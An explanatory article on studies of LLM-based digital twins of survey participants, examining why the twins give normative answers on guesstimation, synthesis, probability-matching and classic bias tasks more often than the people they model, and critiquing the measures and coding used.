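# Why LLM digital twins give the normative answer more often than the people they model

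## Digital twins, judgement tasks and normative answers

In behavioural research, a digital twin is a language model that answers questions as one particular person, based on answers that person has already given. Twins are one kind of simulated participant, which is any language model that takes the place of a human subject. Simulated participants are attractive because a model costs little and can answer the same questionnaire a thousand times without tiring. Companies already sell the service, and one start-up in the field recently raised $100 million, according to *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025).

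A digital twin is a good stand-in for a person only if it answers as that person would, including making the same mistakes. In one part of the study by Peng and colleagues, almost every twin gave the recommended answer on two judgement tasks, while a large minority of the people did not. They class this as hyper-rationality, the tendency of simulated participants to show more knowledge and better reasoning than the people they represent. How much the result matters depends on how the twins are built and who decides which answer to recommend.

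### From language model to assistant

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and gives a probability for every word (or piece of a word) that might come next. To produce text, a program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. Developers train the model on an enormous body of writing, adjusting the numbers slightly after each prediction so that the word that came next in the writing gets a higher probability.

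This first stage yields a base model, which only continues text. Given a survey question, it may answer, or it may equally write five more survey questions, since questionnaires list one question after another. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin by training it on example conversations, so that the most likely continuation of a question becomes a helpful reply. Then they have the model write many replies, score them, and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores may come from human raters, from a second model that imitates the raters, or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Many recent models also learn in training to write out their reasoning before they answer.

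Peng and colleagues use "base LLM" to mean the model underneath the twin, which for most of their twins is OpenAI's GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 is an assistant that has been through post-training, so it is not a base model in the stricter sense.

### How to build a twin

These twins model people from Twin-2K-500, a public data set that Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe in detail in *Database Report*. In January 2025 they invited US adults on Prolific, an online panel of paid survey-takers, and sampled them to represent the country by age, sex and ethnicity. The survey had four waves, and 2,509 people completed the first. The 2,058 who completed all four spent 145 minutes on average and earned $37 each.

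The first three waves held 500 questions, of which 279 came from personality tests. Another 85 tested cognitive abilities such as numeracy and logic, 34 measured economic preferences such as attitudes to risk, and 14 asked for demographic facts. The remaining questions were 48 from classic experiments on biases in judgement and 40 that asked whether the participant would buy a given product at a given price. The fourth wave repeated these last two groups two to four weeks later to test how well people reproduce their own answers. They did so with an accuracy of 81.7%, on a measure explained below, which is a fairer ceiling for a twin than 100%.

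Peng and colleagues then turned each person's record into a twin as follows.

1. A program converts the record into plain text: every question, the options on offer, and the answer the person gave. This comes to about 128,000 characters, roughly the length of a novella.
2. The researchers place that text in the prompt, the material a model reads before it responds, together with an instruction to answer as the person whose past responses it contains.
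3. Below it they put the new survey, in the same version that the human participant saw, with the answers blanked out. A template in JSON, a standard format for structured data, has one slot for each answer.
4. The model fills in the slots. A script checks that every answer is present and within range, and repeats the request if something is wrong.

The same unchanged model answers for all 2,058 people, and the twin of a retired nurse differs from the twin of a student only in the text that comes before the question.

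The profile in the prompt contains the person's wrong answers as well as the right ones, so the model has a fair amount of evidence about how this person makes mistakes. In their own first tests of the twins, Toubia and colleagues had held back the bias experiments and the pricing questions to check predictions against, but Peng and colleagues included the whole record. The prompt also explicitly allows for mistakes by instructing the model to simulate the person while "accounting for human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases". An earlier prompt, which Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) printed in *Twin-2K-500*, the preprint of their report, only instructed the model to be consistent with the profile and pay attention to format.

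Peng and colleagues call the complete record the full persona. They also ran two reduced versions for comparison. The demographics-only persona gives the model only the 14 demographic facts: region, sex, age, education, race, citizenship, marital status, religion, religious attendance, political party, income, ideology, household size and employment. The empty persona gives it nothing about the person, so every participant's prompt is the same except for any differences in the survey itself. An empty persona is not strictly a twin, since it models nobody. Its answers show how the assistant responds by default when asked to answer as an unspecified human. A full persona has to improve on that default to justify asking participants two and a half hours of questions.

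### What people should answer and what they do answer

In the argument "All mammals can walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales can walk", the conclusion logically follows from the premises, meaning that if both premises were true, the conclusion would have to be true as well. Many people nevertheless say that it doesn't follow, because they know that whales cannot walk, a tendency psychologists call belief bias.

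"Yes, it follows" is the normative answer, the one that a stated standard recommends. The proportion of people who give it is a descriptive fact that one can only learn by asking them. Toubia and colleagues report that the Twin-2K-500 panel averaged 6.98 on a test of 12 syllogisms, which are two-premise arguments like this one, and that nobody scored above 11. While a logic tutor should score 12, a simulation of the panel should score about 7 and get wrong the items that the panel got wrong.

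Some standards have much more authority than others. The rules of logic are among the firmest, because anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument and rejects its conclusion has contradicted themselves. The rules of probability are nearly as firm. If someone's probabilities break them, a bookmaker can offer that person a set of bets that each seem fair to them but together lose money whatever happens. There is still room to argue about whether people understood a particular puzzle as its author intended. A decision-making framework has less authority. Its advice may be very good, but a person who ignores it has not contradicted themselves and need not lose any bets.

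### Quantitative Intuition

The standard behind the two tasks is advisory. It comes from Quantitative Intuition (QI), a framework for business executives that Frank, Magnone and Netzer set out in *Decisions Over Decimals* (2022). They define QI as the ability to decide on incomplete information by asking precise questions, putting data in context and synthesizing. They complain that managers who have plenty of data keep asking for more, hoping for a certainty that data cannot supply. Oded Netzer, of Columbia Business School, is also one of the researchers who ran the twin study.

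Guesstimation, the first of the two skills, means making a rough numerical estimate from incomplete information instead of declining or waiting for more data. In the book's chapter on the subject, Magnone and colleagues recommend back-of-the-envelope arithmetic as a check on other people's figures, and say that the habit of approximating grows into a feel for numbers. Christopher Frank gives an example in a later essay, *The art of being approximately right*. A group of business students had forecast annual revenue of $32 million for a farm lodge in Guatemala by starting from the size of the world eco-tourism market and narrowing it down. Netzer, who knew little about tourism, reasoned that such a place would have at most 50 rooms, charge at most $300 a night, and fill its rooms on perhaps 250 nights a year, which comes to $3.75 million. His inputs were rough, but the estimate was good enough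 to show that the forecast was about eight times too high.

The second skill, synthesis, means drawing a conclusion from several pieces of data rather than summarising each one. According to the book, the results of an analysis are only a collection of facts until someone connects them, adds judgement and arrives at a recommendation. Magnone and colleagues treat failing to do this as common. In a shorter presentation of the book, Frank and colleagues give the example of a junior hospital doctor who reports a patient's vital signs and test results to a senior colleague and stops there. The senior doctor, who has never seen the patient, wants to know what the junior thinks is wrong. Synthesis is useful in practice because, without it, meetings keep returning to what the data are and never reach what they mean or what to do about them.

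This is sensible advice, and *In a data-led world, intuition still matters*, a review in strategy+business, describes it as broadly similar to what any sensible person would do. But it has limits. Frank would not want rough estimates used in designing a vaccine or launching a space shuttle, and he argues that the confidence one needs depends on the decision and the consequences of being wrong. Someone who declines to guess in a survey may be muddled about numbers, but they may also be cautious or have learned at work not to invent figures. Calling their answer non-normative means only that QI recommends a different one.

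A twin is meant to give its person's answer, so if it gives a different one, the simulation has failed, however well justified the normative standard is. The strength of the standard does matter for explaining the failure. A twin that beats its person on a syllogism has reasoned better. The explanation is less certain for guesstimation. The model might prefer the recommended option because it understands the problem better, or simply because its training has taught it to favour the kind of answer taught in business schools.

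### Measuring the match

Peng and colleagues use two main measures, and the two can disagree completely. The first is individual-level accuracy. For one question, take the distance between each person's answer and their twin's, average it over all the pairs, divide by the range of the scale, and subtract the result from one:

accuracy = 1 − (average of |person − twin|) / range

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the distance is 1, the range is 6, and the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Peng and colleagues found that answers drawn at random from the scale average 0.629 across their questions, so a score between 0.60 and 0.69 is little or no better than chance.

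The second measure is the correlation across people, which reflects how well the twins' answers to a question rank the people who answered it. Write x for a person's answer, y for the twin's, and x̄ and ȳ for the two averages. Then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The correlation is 1 when the twins' answers rise with the people's in an exact straight line, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when they fall in an exact straight line as the people's rise. It does not measure whether the twins' answers are too high or too low overall.

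Suppose four people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and two methods each produce a set of twins for them.

| | Person | Twin, method A | Twin, method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Carla | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Dev | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Accuracy | | 0.917 | 0.500 |
| Correlation | | 0 | 1 |

Method A is highly accurate, never more than a point out, but its twins are useless for telling who scores higher than whom. Method B puts everyone three points too low but ranks them perfectly. The better choice depends on the purpose. A firm could use method B to find its keenest customers, but a researcher could not use it to measure how keen people are.

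It also matters whether a correlation is computed across people or across questions. An earlier project, which built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews, reported much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues did, but it computed them across questions for each person. A twin can score well on that measure by giving high ratings to whatever most people rate highly, without capturing anything that distinguishes the person it models.

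On a question with only two options, such as whether to estimate or not, every distance is either zero or the whole range, so accuracy is the share of pairs that match. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose the normative answer and all 100 of their twins do. Accuracy is then 0.60, and the correlation is undefined because the twins' answers do not vary (Peng and colleagues enter such cases as zero when they compare personas). Neither figure shows that all the errors are toward the normative answer. The normative gap, which is the share of twins giving the normative answer minus the share of their human counterparts giving it, does show this. Here it is 40 percentage points.

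## The guesstimation and synthesis experiment

The two tasks belong to a survey on Quantitative Intuition, one of 19 sub-studies in which Peng and colleagues put the same questions to people and to their twins. The other sub-studies cover topics such as creativity, privacy and political donations, and the 19 together yield 164 outcomes. The researchers ran them all between April and June 2025. Their first preprint, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), came out that September. Science Advances published the study a year later, and Gupta (2026) reported on it for Science News in *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research*. The news release, Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, lists hyper-rationality as one of five ways in which twins distort the people they model, but does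 not mention guesstimation or synthesis. The supplement covers those results in only two paragraphs, although the effects are large.

### What the researchers asked

The sub-study was mainly a trial of a new questionnaire that measures how far a person has the habits of mind QI recommends. Peng and colleagues wanted to know whether twins would answer it the way the people they model had. The comparison they describe as preregistered (planned and recorded before they collected the data) is between the twins' questionnaire scores and those people's scores.

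They invited 2,000 members of the Twin-2K-500 panel, and 1,435 responded. Following rules they had fixed in advance, they dropped 108 people who failed at least one of two attention checks, eight who gave the same answer to every item from the 32nd to the 38th, and one who finished in under 150 seconds, when the average was 789. That left 1,323. (The exclusions add up to 117 although only 112 people went, presumably because a few of them broke more than one rule.)

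Each participant rated themselves on 38 items, 19 about a quantitative mindset and 19 about an intuitive one, and then rated their current or former organisation on 16 more. They also answered two questions that Peng and colleagues call behavioural. In the closed question, the researchers gave participants some information and challenged them to address a problem by guesstimation. In the open question, they asked participants to explain a struggling company's situation from data, and the normative answer was to synthesise the data rather than mainly summarise them.

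Neither the paper nor its supplement includes the wording of these two questions or the answer options for the closed one, though Peng and colleagues have made their data and code public. The omission matters because several doubts about the result depend on the wording.

"Behavioural" is also a generous word, since participants only picked an option or typed a few lines on a survey page, without staking money on an estimate or advising a real company. Still, they had to use data to answer the two questions, whereas they only described themselves in the questionnaire.

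The twins had full personas and ran on GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how often the program picks a less likely word. At 0 it always picks the most likely word, at 1 it follows the model's own probabilities, and at 0.7 it favors likely words somewhat more than those probabilities do.

The researchers developed the questionnaire alongside the study, so OpenAI cannot have trained the model on it, and Peng and colleagues consider the test a strong one for this reason. The timing rules out leakage, in which a model reproduces a published result from its training data. But a model could easily recognise the recommended answers to these unseen questions, because the advice behind them was not new. *Decisions Over Decimals* appeared in October 2022, two and a half years before this version of GPT-4.1, and praise for back-of-the-envelope estimates is much older.

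### What people and twins answered

| | People | Twins | Normative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to guesstimate | 59.4% | 99.9% | 40.5 points |
| Synthesised the data | 71.5% | 99.8% | 28.3 points |

One of the 1,323 twins did not choose to guesstimate, compared with about 537 people. All of those people, except possibly one, had a twin that gave the opposite answer. On the open question, 99.8% of the twins did not summarise, so two or three did, compared with about 377 people.

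The twins' guesstimation answers predicted individuals' behavior about as accurately as a rule that ignores the profiles and predicts "will guesstimate" for everyone. That rule is right about 786 people. The twins were right about 787 if the one twin that didn't guesstimate was modeled on a person who also didn't, and 785 otherwise. Using two and a half hours of survey answers from each participant therefore added at most one correct prediction.

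Chance does not explain gaps this large. With 1,323 people, the 95% margin of error on each human percentage is under three points, and Peng and colleagues report p < 0.001 for both differences.

The temperature setting doesn't explain the twins' near-unanimous answers either, although a temperature of 0.7 does make the likelier answer more frequent. On a question with two options, a temperature T raises the model's odds for an option to the power 1/T. If the model had given every twin the correct human probability of guesstimating, 59.4%, the odds would be 1.46 to 1. Raising that to the power 1/0.7 gives 1.72 to 1, or 63%. To get 1,322 of 1,323 twins to guesstimate, the model must have put the probability above 99% for a typical person before the temperature was applied.

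### Describing oneself and doing the task

The same twins did much better on the questionnaire. The table gives each part's average score, with the standard deviation (how widely the scores spread) in brackets, and the correlation across people.

| | People | Twins | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own quantitative mindset | 3.579 (0.451) | 3.573 (0.355) | 0.513 |
| Own intuitive mindset | 3.478 (0.412) | 3.713 (0.394) | 0.481 |
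| Organisation's quantitative mindset | 3.580 (0.643) | 3.014 (0.418) | 0.252 |
| Organisation's intuitive mindset | 3.219 (0.486) | 3.479 (0.280) | 0.196 |

A correlation of about 0.5 is high for this study, where the average across all 164 outcomes was 0.197. The correlation was also positive and statistically significant for 35 of the 38 individual self-ratings, even after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. The twins' ratings were also coherent. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a scale's items vary together, was 0.776 for twins and 0.788 for people on the quantitative items, and 0.866 for twins and 0.753 for people on the intuitive items.

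The twins' average closely matched the human average only in the first row (3.573 to 3.579), although Peng and colleagues describe the averages as quite similar. The twins rated their own intuitive mindset 0.57 of a human standard deviation too high, the organisation's intuitive mindset 0.53 too high, and its quantitative mindset 0.88 too low. The average miss across the whole study was 0.352. The twins therefore ranked people moderately well on self-description but got the general level right only some of the time.

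The ranking reflects what the profile in each prompt contains. Each profile has hundreds of self-descriptions, some of which overlap with the new questionnaire. Among the human participants, the quantitative score correlated at 0.380 with need for cognition, a standard measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard, and at 0.320 with conscientiousness. The intuitive score correlated at 0.428 with openness. A model given a person's answers on those traits can make a decent guess at the new items. The correlations fall by half or more for items about the person's workplace, which the profile doesn't cover.

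Twins reproduce what people say about themselves and miss what they do. This is less damning than it sounds, because Peng and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between people's own questionnaire scores and whether they guesstimated or synthesised. They had included the two behavioural questions to check the questionnaire. If it measured Quantitative Intuition, people with high scores should have done both more often. With 1,323 people, even a correlation of 0.08 would have had roughly an 80% chance of being detected at the usual significance threshold, so any link must be weak.

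People's descriptions of their own quantitative habits, then, barely predicted whether they would guesstimate a few minutes away in the same survey. Even a twin with a perfect description of its person's self-image would have had little basis for predicting that person's choice. This partly explains why the twins failed to pick out which people would decline, but not why the twins themselves almost never declined. A simulation can match the overall rate by having about 40% of its twins decline, even if it can't identify which people would.

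### Whether guesstimating is the right answer

All of this assumes that guesstimating is the normative answer. The argument for this is that an error in an estimate often makes no difference to the decision. Frank and colleagues open their chapter on intuition for numbers with the line "It is better to be roughly right than precisely wrong", which they credit to John Maynard Keynes. For example, suppose a café owner is deciding whether to open on Mondays. Staff and electricity would cost $400, and based on other weekdays, she expects to take between $600 and $1,200 after paying for ingredients. She doesn't need to wait for better figures, because opening would be profitable at both ends of the range.

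Now suppose that her range runs from $200 to $1,200. A month's trial might change her mind, and whether to run one depends on what it costs. Decision theory has a general rule for this. More information is worth getting when

(chance that it changes the decision) × (average gain when it does) > cost of getting it

The rule sometimes favours a rough estimate now and sometimes waiting. Two people who both reason well can therefore disagree about whether to guesstimate if they make different assumptions about the stakes or how hard it would be to find out more. Unless the closed question specified these things, an unknown number of the 40.6% who did not guesstimate gave a sensible answer.

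The wording could also support the other side of the argument. If the question explicitly told participants to make a rough estimate, then guesstimating is the right answer simply because the instructions asked for it, and declining looks like not doing the exercise. Peng and colleagues say they "challenged" respondents to address the problem by guesstimation, which suggests this reading but doesn't settle it. If this reading is correct, the twins' near-unanimous answers would be evidence that GPT-4.1 follows instructions, but not much evidence about whether it reasons better than people.

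Netzer helped write both the standard and the study, which also raises a question of independence. The framework is a commercial product too, though neither fact makes its advice wrong. In slides on recruitment, *The Smartest Person in the Room* (Frank, Magnone and Netzer, 2022) puts a trademark sign on the framework's name and lists synthesis among the skills that employers should hire for.

These objections don't shrink the gap either. Whether or not the recommended option is the right one, 99.9% of twins chose it, compared with 59.4% of people. The objections do weaken the case for calling this "hyper-rationality". On the guesstimation question, it would be safer to say that the twins agreed with a business school's recommendation.

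### Whether the survey gave the answer away

Rating 38 statements about quantitative and intuitive thinking gives participants a fair idea of what the survey's designers value. Psychologists call such hints demand characteristics, and they can push answers towards what the researcher seems to want. Peng and colleagues list the questionnaire before the behavioural questions, which suggests that participants completed it first, although they don't state the order in the supplement.

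The question order hardly matters for the twins, because the researchers put the whole survey into one prompt. The model could see all 54 ratings and both behavioural questions before it gave its first answer, whereas a person taking the survey had seen only the pages up to that point. If the behavioural questions came first, the ratings gave the twins a large hint that the people didn't have when they answered. If they came last, both had the same hint, and the model may have made more use of it.

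Some evidence counts against a strong effect of this kind. A model that had inferred which traits the designers valued, and was answering accordingly, could have rated every person highly on the questionnaire. On the quantitative items, however, the twins' average was within 0.006 of the people's. In a different sub-study, Peng and colleagues tested directly whether twins respond more than people to survey instructions. When asked to consider the opposing side of an issue, people shifted their attitudes by 6.17 points on average and twins by only 2.80, though a slight difference in wording between the two versions may have contributed. Neither result is decisive. The profile contains plenty of evidence about a person's traits, which would limit any inflation of the self-ratings, but very little about how the person handles an incomplete set of figures, so a hint would have the most influence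 on that kind of task.

Unlike the other objections to the guesstimation result, this one could shrink the gap by an amount that is still unknown. It would be easy to test, because the profiles are public and anyone can give the twins the two behavioural questions without the questionnaire. If the twins then guesstimated at about the human rate, the survey's design would be the cause of the gap. Researchers who run ordinary surveys through twins in a single prompt would still have the same problem, since most surveys contain hints about their purpose.

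### Telling a synthesis from a summary

Answers to the closed question needed no interpretation, because each participant picked an option. The open question produced 2,646 written answers, half from people and half from twins. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, to decide which of these were syntheses. A research assistant independently classified 20 of the answers and got the same result as the model on every one.

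Agreement on all 20 sampled answers is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the model and the assistant disagreed on 14% of all the answers, a random sample of 20 would still show perfect agreement about one time in twenty (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). The evidence is even weaker for summaries, the category that matters. About 86% of all the answers were labeled "synthesis", so a random 20 would contain only about three summaries, nearly all of them by people. A classifier that labeled every answer a synthesis would have agreed with the assistant on the other 17.

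An error rate of 14% would erase the synthesis gap if every mistake favored the twins. With 14% of human answers wrongly marked as summaries and 14% of twin answers wrongly marked as syntheses, the true figures would be 85.5% for people and 85.8% for twins. That is the worst case, but a single bias toward polished prose could produce both kinds of mistake. Assistants write in full paragraphs and link sentences with phrases such as "this suggests that", while people on a survey panel often type fragments. "Costs up, customers leaving, they priced themselves out" is a synthesis, because it combines two facts to reach a cause, but a careless reader might take it for a list. A polished paragraph that goes through the figures one at a time, with a "therefore" near the end, could pass as a synthesis without containing one. GPT-4o mini may be especially prone to this bias, because it comes from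 the same developer as the twins' model and writes in much the same style.

The size of this bias is unknown, and a moderate bias probably wouldn't explain the whole 28-point gap. But the synthesis figures deserve less confidence than the guesstimation figures. Two human coders could resolve most of the doubt by coding a few hundred answers without knowing which came from twins.

The labels separate syntheses from summaries, but they also do not record whether a conclusion is original or even correct, and better coding of the same two categories would not change that. Writing for Columbia Business School, Netzer argues that better leaders stand out by drawing different conclusions from the same data everyone else has. Nearly all the twins drew some conclusion about the struggling company, but the sub-study did not address whether their diagnoses were better than those of the people who also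 drew one.

### Careless participants and participants with AI help

Online panels always include some people who click through without reading, and the attention checks will not have caught them all. Suppose that on the guesstimation question, a share e of the participants chose at random between guesstimating and not guesstimating, while all the others guesstimated. The overall share who guesstimated would then be 1 − e/2, so e would have to be 81% to bring it down to 59.4%. If the question had four options and only one was normative, e would still have to be 54%. Both figures are implausible for people who passed two attention checks and spent an average of 13 minutes on the survey. If a more realistic 10% answered at random between two options, 60.4% of the attentive participants would have guesstimated, compared with 59.4% of all participants.

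Carelessness is a better explanation for the open question. Writing a synthesis takes effort, and listing a few figures is an easy way to get to the next page, particularly after 54 ratings. Many of the 28.5% who summarised may have been able to synthesise but not bothered. If so, the task measured willingness as much as skill, and the twins' near-perfect score reflects that a language model does not get tired or bored.

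That would change the explanation for the gap but not its size, because the twins have to predict the panelists' answers, including those given with little effort.

Some participants may have had a chatbot answer for them, a growing worry in online surveys. Those answers would presumably resemble the twins' answers, so they would raise the human percentages and make the gap look smaller than it is. If 10% of the participants had pasted in AI answers that were all syntheses, the synthesis rate among the rest would be (71.5 − 10) / 90, or 68.3%, and the true gap would be about three points wider than published.

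### Two questions and one model

The small p-values overstate the evidence because they are calculated as if the 1,323 twins were separate respondents. A single model, GPT-4.1, gave all the twins' answers, each time with a different profile in the prompt, and the profile made almost no difference on these two questions. The tests establish that the human panel and GPT-4.1 differ on these questions. They cannot show that the same would happen with another company in trouble, or with a problem where the sensible course is to refuse to guess.

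That last case would be the most informative, because in both tasks the normative answer is also the more forthcoming one. It gives a number instead of declining to estimate, or a conclusion instead of only the facts. An assistant whose training favours helpful replies would lean that way whether or not it was good advice. A question where, by QI's own standard, people should hold off, such as an estimate that a vaccine's safety depends on, would distinguish good judgement from a habit of answering. The case for calling the twins rational would be much stronger if they declined to answer it. If they guessed anyway, judgement would explain little of their 99.9% on the original question.

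## The same pattern in other judgement tasks, and its exceptions

The standard for guesstimation and synthesis comes from a business framework. The same panel also did tasks whose correct answers follow from probability theory, and the gap is even larger on one of them.

### Probability matching

Suppose someone is about to roll a die with four red faces and two green ones, over and over, and you win a dollar each time you predict the colour. The best strategy is to say red every time, which wins on 4/6, or 67%, of rolls on average. Many people instead say red about two-thirds of the time and green about a third, copying the proportions of the die. Psychologists call this probability matching. Its share of wins is only

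(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9, or 56%.

Toubia and colleagues gave their panel a probability-matching task. People chose the maximising strategy only about 30% of the time, while the twins always chose it. The normative gap is about 70 points, compared with 40.5 for guesstimation. This gap is also better evidence that the twins reason better than the people, because matching probabilities just makes a person win less often, whereas someone may have a good reason for declining to guesstimate.

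Unlike the twins in the guesstimation study, these ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller version of GPT-4.1, and their profiles left out the bias experiments. The profiles showed how a person had done on logic and numeracy questions, but not whether that person had shown similar biases before.

Another task offers a vaccine against a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it, but the vaccine kills 5% of the people who take it. Taking the vaccine halves the risk of death for someone who expects to catch the flu, but about 45% of people refused it both times Toubia and colleagues asked. Psychologists call this omission bias, a preference for harm from doing nothing over a smaller harm from acting. Only 4.0% of the twins refused the vaccine.

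This gap is harder to interpret than the one on probability matching because vaccination, unlike the coloured dice in that task, is a political subject in the United States, and the twins' political views also differed from the panel's. For example, about 45% of the panel supported increased deportations, while 74.1% of the twins opposed them. The model may have accepted the vaccine because it compared 5% with 10%, or because it tends to favour vaccines.

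### Which classic biases the twins showed

Probability matching and the vaccine question are two of 16 classic experiments in the data set. The human panel showed the textbook bias in 15 of them. The exception was the base-rate problem, in which participants judge whether a man is an engineer after learning that his group contains either 30 or 70 engineers. The original participants in the 1970s ignored that number, but both the panel and the twins used it.

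Of the 15 biases that people did show, the GPT-4.1 mini twins fully reproduced eight:

- **Framing.** People take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses than when the same choice is described in terms of gains.
- **The Linda problem.** Some participants rate how likely it is that a woman called Linda is a bank teller, and others how likely it is that she is a feminist bank teller. The second group gives higher ratings, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.
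- **Relative savings.** People are readier to drive to another shop when the saving is a large share of the price, even if the amount saved is the same.
- **Myside bias.** Americans are more willing to see a German car banned in the United States than an American car banned in Germany.
- **Less is more.** A gamble looks more attractive when it includes a possible loss.
- **Buying and selling prices.** People demand more money to accept a risk than they would pay to get rid of it.
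- **False consensus.** People who support a policy overestimate how many others support it, and people who oppose it underestimate this.
- **Denominator neglect.** Many people would rather draw from a large tray with 8 winning marbles in 100 than from a small one with 1 in 10.

The twins partly reproduced two more effects. One was anchoring, where an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it. The twins showed it when estimating the height of a redwood but not the number of African countries in the United Nations, which nearly all of them knew. The other was the tendency to assume that beneficial things are also safe, which people showed for three of four items and the twins for one.

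The remaining five were probability matching, omission bias, outcome bias, the Allais problem and the sunk cost fallacy. In the outcome bias experiment, people judge a doctor's decision to operate more favourably if the patient did well. The twins approved of the decision regardless of the outcome.

The Allais problem asks people to choose between a safer gamble and a riskier one with a bigger prize, in two versions. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, someone who prefers the safer gamble in one version should prefer it in the other. People's choices shifted between versions, but every twin took the safer gamble in both. The theory allows this but doesn't require it. Taking the riskier gamble in both versions is also consistent, so a population of perfectly consistent people would still disagree about how much risk to take.

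The sunk cost result is odder. People who had already spent money they could not get back planned to buy more at a coffee shop than people who had not. A rational shopper would ignore that spending. The twins planned to buy *less* after spending the money, so it affected their decision too, but in the opposite direction. Toubia and colleagues do not explain this. Hyper-rationality can't fully explain the reversal if it predicts no effect.

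### The same experiments with six other models

All of these results came from one small OpenAI model. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) built twins of the same people with six other models: three versions of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max, Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They counted how many of the 16 human results each model's twins reproduced.

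| Model | Results reproduced, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 11 |

Some of the earlier findings hold up very well. All six models maximised on the probability matching task. The sunk cost effect was reversed in every model except V4-Flash. Vaccine refusal ranged from 0.2% to 9.4% in the other five, so GPT-4.1 mini's low figure was not due to one developer's training. But all six models reproduced the Linda effect and false consensus, as GPT-4.1 mini had.

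Other findings depended on the model. GPT-4.1 mini showed the framing effect, but Qwen was the only one of these six models that also did. The DeepSeek twins avoided risk whether the question was framed in terms of gains or losses. The two older DeepSeek models and Qwen reproduced both outcome bias and the Allais pattern, which GPT-4.1 mini had not shown. Qwen's twins reversed the link between risk and benefit, rating beneficial things as more dangerous.

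V4-Flash is the most important exception. Unlike V3.1, it showed the sunk cost fallacy, myside bias, omission bias, denominator neglect and the human result on the base-rate problem. It lost only the Allais pattern, which V3.1 had shown. Zhang and Ma gave both models the same profiles and the same kind of prompt, so the difference must come from the model or its default settings. A newer model is evidently not always more rational in a persona than its predecessor. But V4-Flash still did not show the framing effect, the less-is-more effect or probability matching, and it showed the link between risk and benefit for only two items.

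Almost none of this shows up in overall accuracy, which ranged only from 67.8% to 72.0% across the six models. The two older DeepSeek models had the highest scores, even though they reproduced four fewer results than V4-Flash. Models could also reproduce a bias in the group without accurately predicting which people had it. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than random answers would produce.

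### When the question contains its own answer

The tasks differ in whether a single participant has enough information to notice the mistake. In probability matching, the vaccine question and the marble trays, the question contains everything needed to work out the better option. In most of the other experiments, each participant sees one of two versions, and the bias appears only when a researcher compares the groups. For example, participants who rate how likely Linda is to be a feminist bank teller don't contradict themselves, because they never rate how likely she is to be a bank teller.

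Seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini, took these tests. They showed the human bias in 3 of 21 cases on the three tasks where the question contains the answer, and in 35 of 63 cases on nine tasks that compare groups. The second count excludes anchoring, where the result depended on which fact the question asked about. The comparison is rough because there are only three tasks of the first kind and three of the seven models are closely related. Sunk cost is an exception to the pattern, since that experiment compares groups but only one model showed the human effect.

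Even so, the difference suggests that twins diverge most from people when the normative answer can be worked out during the task. This was possible in guesstimation and synthesis, where participants were given the data and asked to use it.

### Decoys

Classic experiments have a drawback as tests because a model's training data may include descriptions of them. Peng and colleagues therefore wrote new shopping choices for one sub-study. They asked 501 people and their twins to choose from sets of two or three printers, televisions or phone plans, described by price and quality.

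The third option was a decoy. Say that printer A is cheap and basic and printer B is expensive and good. Adding a printer that costs more than B and prints worse should not help B, since nobody should want the new one. In practice it often does help, which researchers call the attraction effect. It violates a basic condition on stable preferences:

P(choose B from three options) ≤ P(choose B from two options)

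People showed the attraction effect. Their regression coefficient for the decoy was 0.18 (p = 0.01), where a positive number means the decoy helped its target. The twins' coefficient was −0.24, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

A different decoy, such as a printer that is even better and more expensive than B, makes one option look like a sensible middle choice. The people as a whole didn't show this compromise effect (coefficient 0.06, p = 0.38), although Peng and colleagues count the twins' failure to show it as evidence of hyper-rationality. Only the more attentive people, judging by how long they took, showed the effect. The twins chose the middle option less often once the third option was added (coefficient −0.54, highly significant). This differs from what the people did, but it need not be irrational, since some twins may have liked the new printer best.

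The twins chose the target option far more often than people did overall, including when there was no decoy. If nearly all of them already chose printer B without a decoy, adding one could do little to increase its share. The attraction result therefore shows that the twins failed to reproduce a human bias, but it is weaker evidence that they were unaffected by decoys.

### Defaults and leakage

The study of defaults produced the clearest case of twins being *less* rational than the people they model. A default effect occurs when people stick with the option that applies if they do nothing. Peng and colleagues gave 600 people and their twins two choices that each had a default. One was whether to be an organ donor, worded exactly as in a famous published experiment. The other was between a green electricity supplier and a cheaper conventional one.

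| | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Organ donation, default effect | 0.09 (p = 0.28) | 0.92 (p < 0.001) |
| Green energy, default effect | 0.50 (p < 0.001) | 0.14 (p = 0.08) |

The twins were far more likely than people to remain donors when donation was the default, but slightly less likely to sign up when they had to opt in. In the first condition, 88% of twins remained donors, compared with 61% of people. The figures across both conditions were 71% and 59%, so if the two conditions were about equal in size, roughly 54% of twins and 57% of people signed up in the second.

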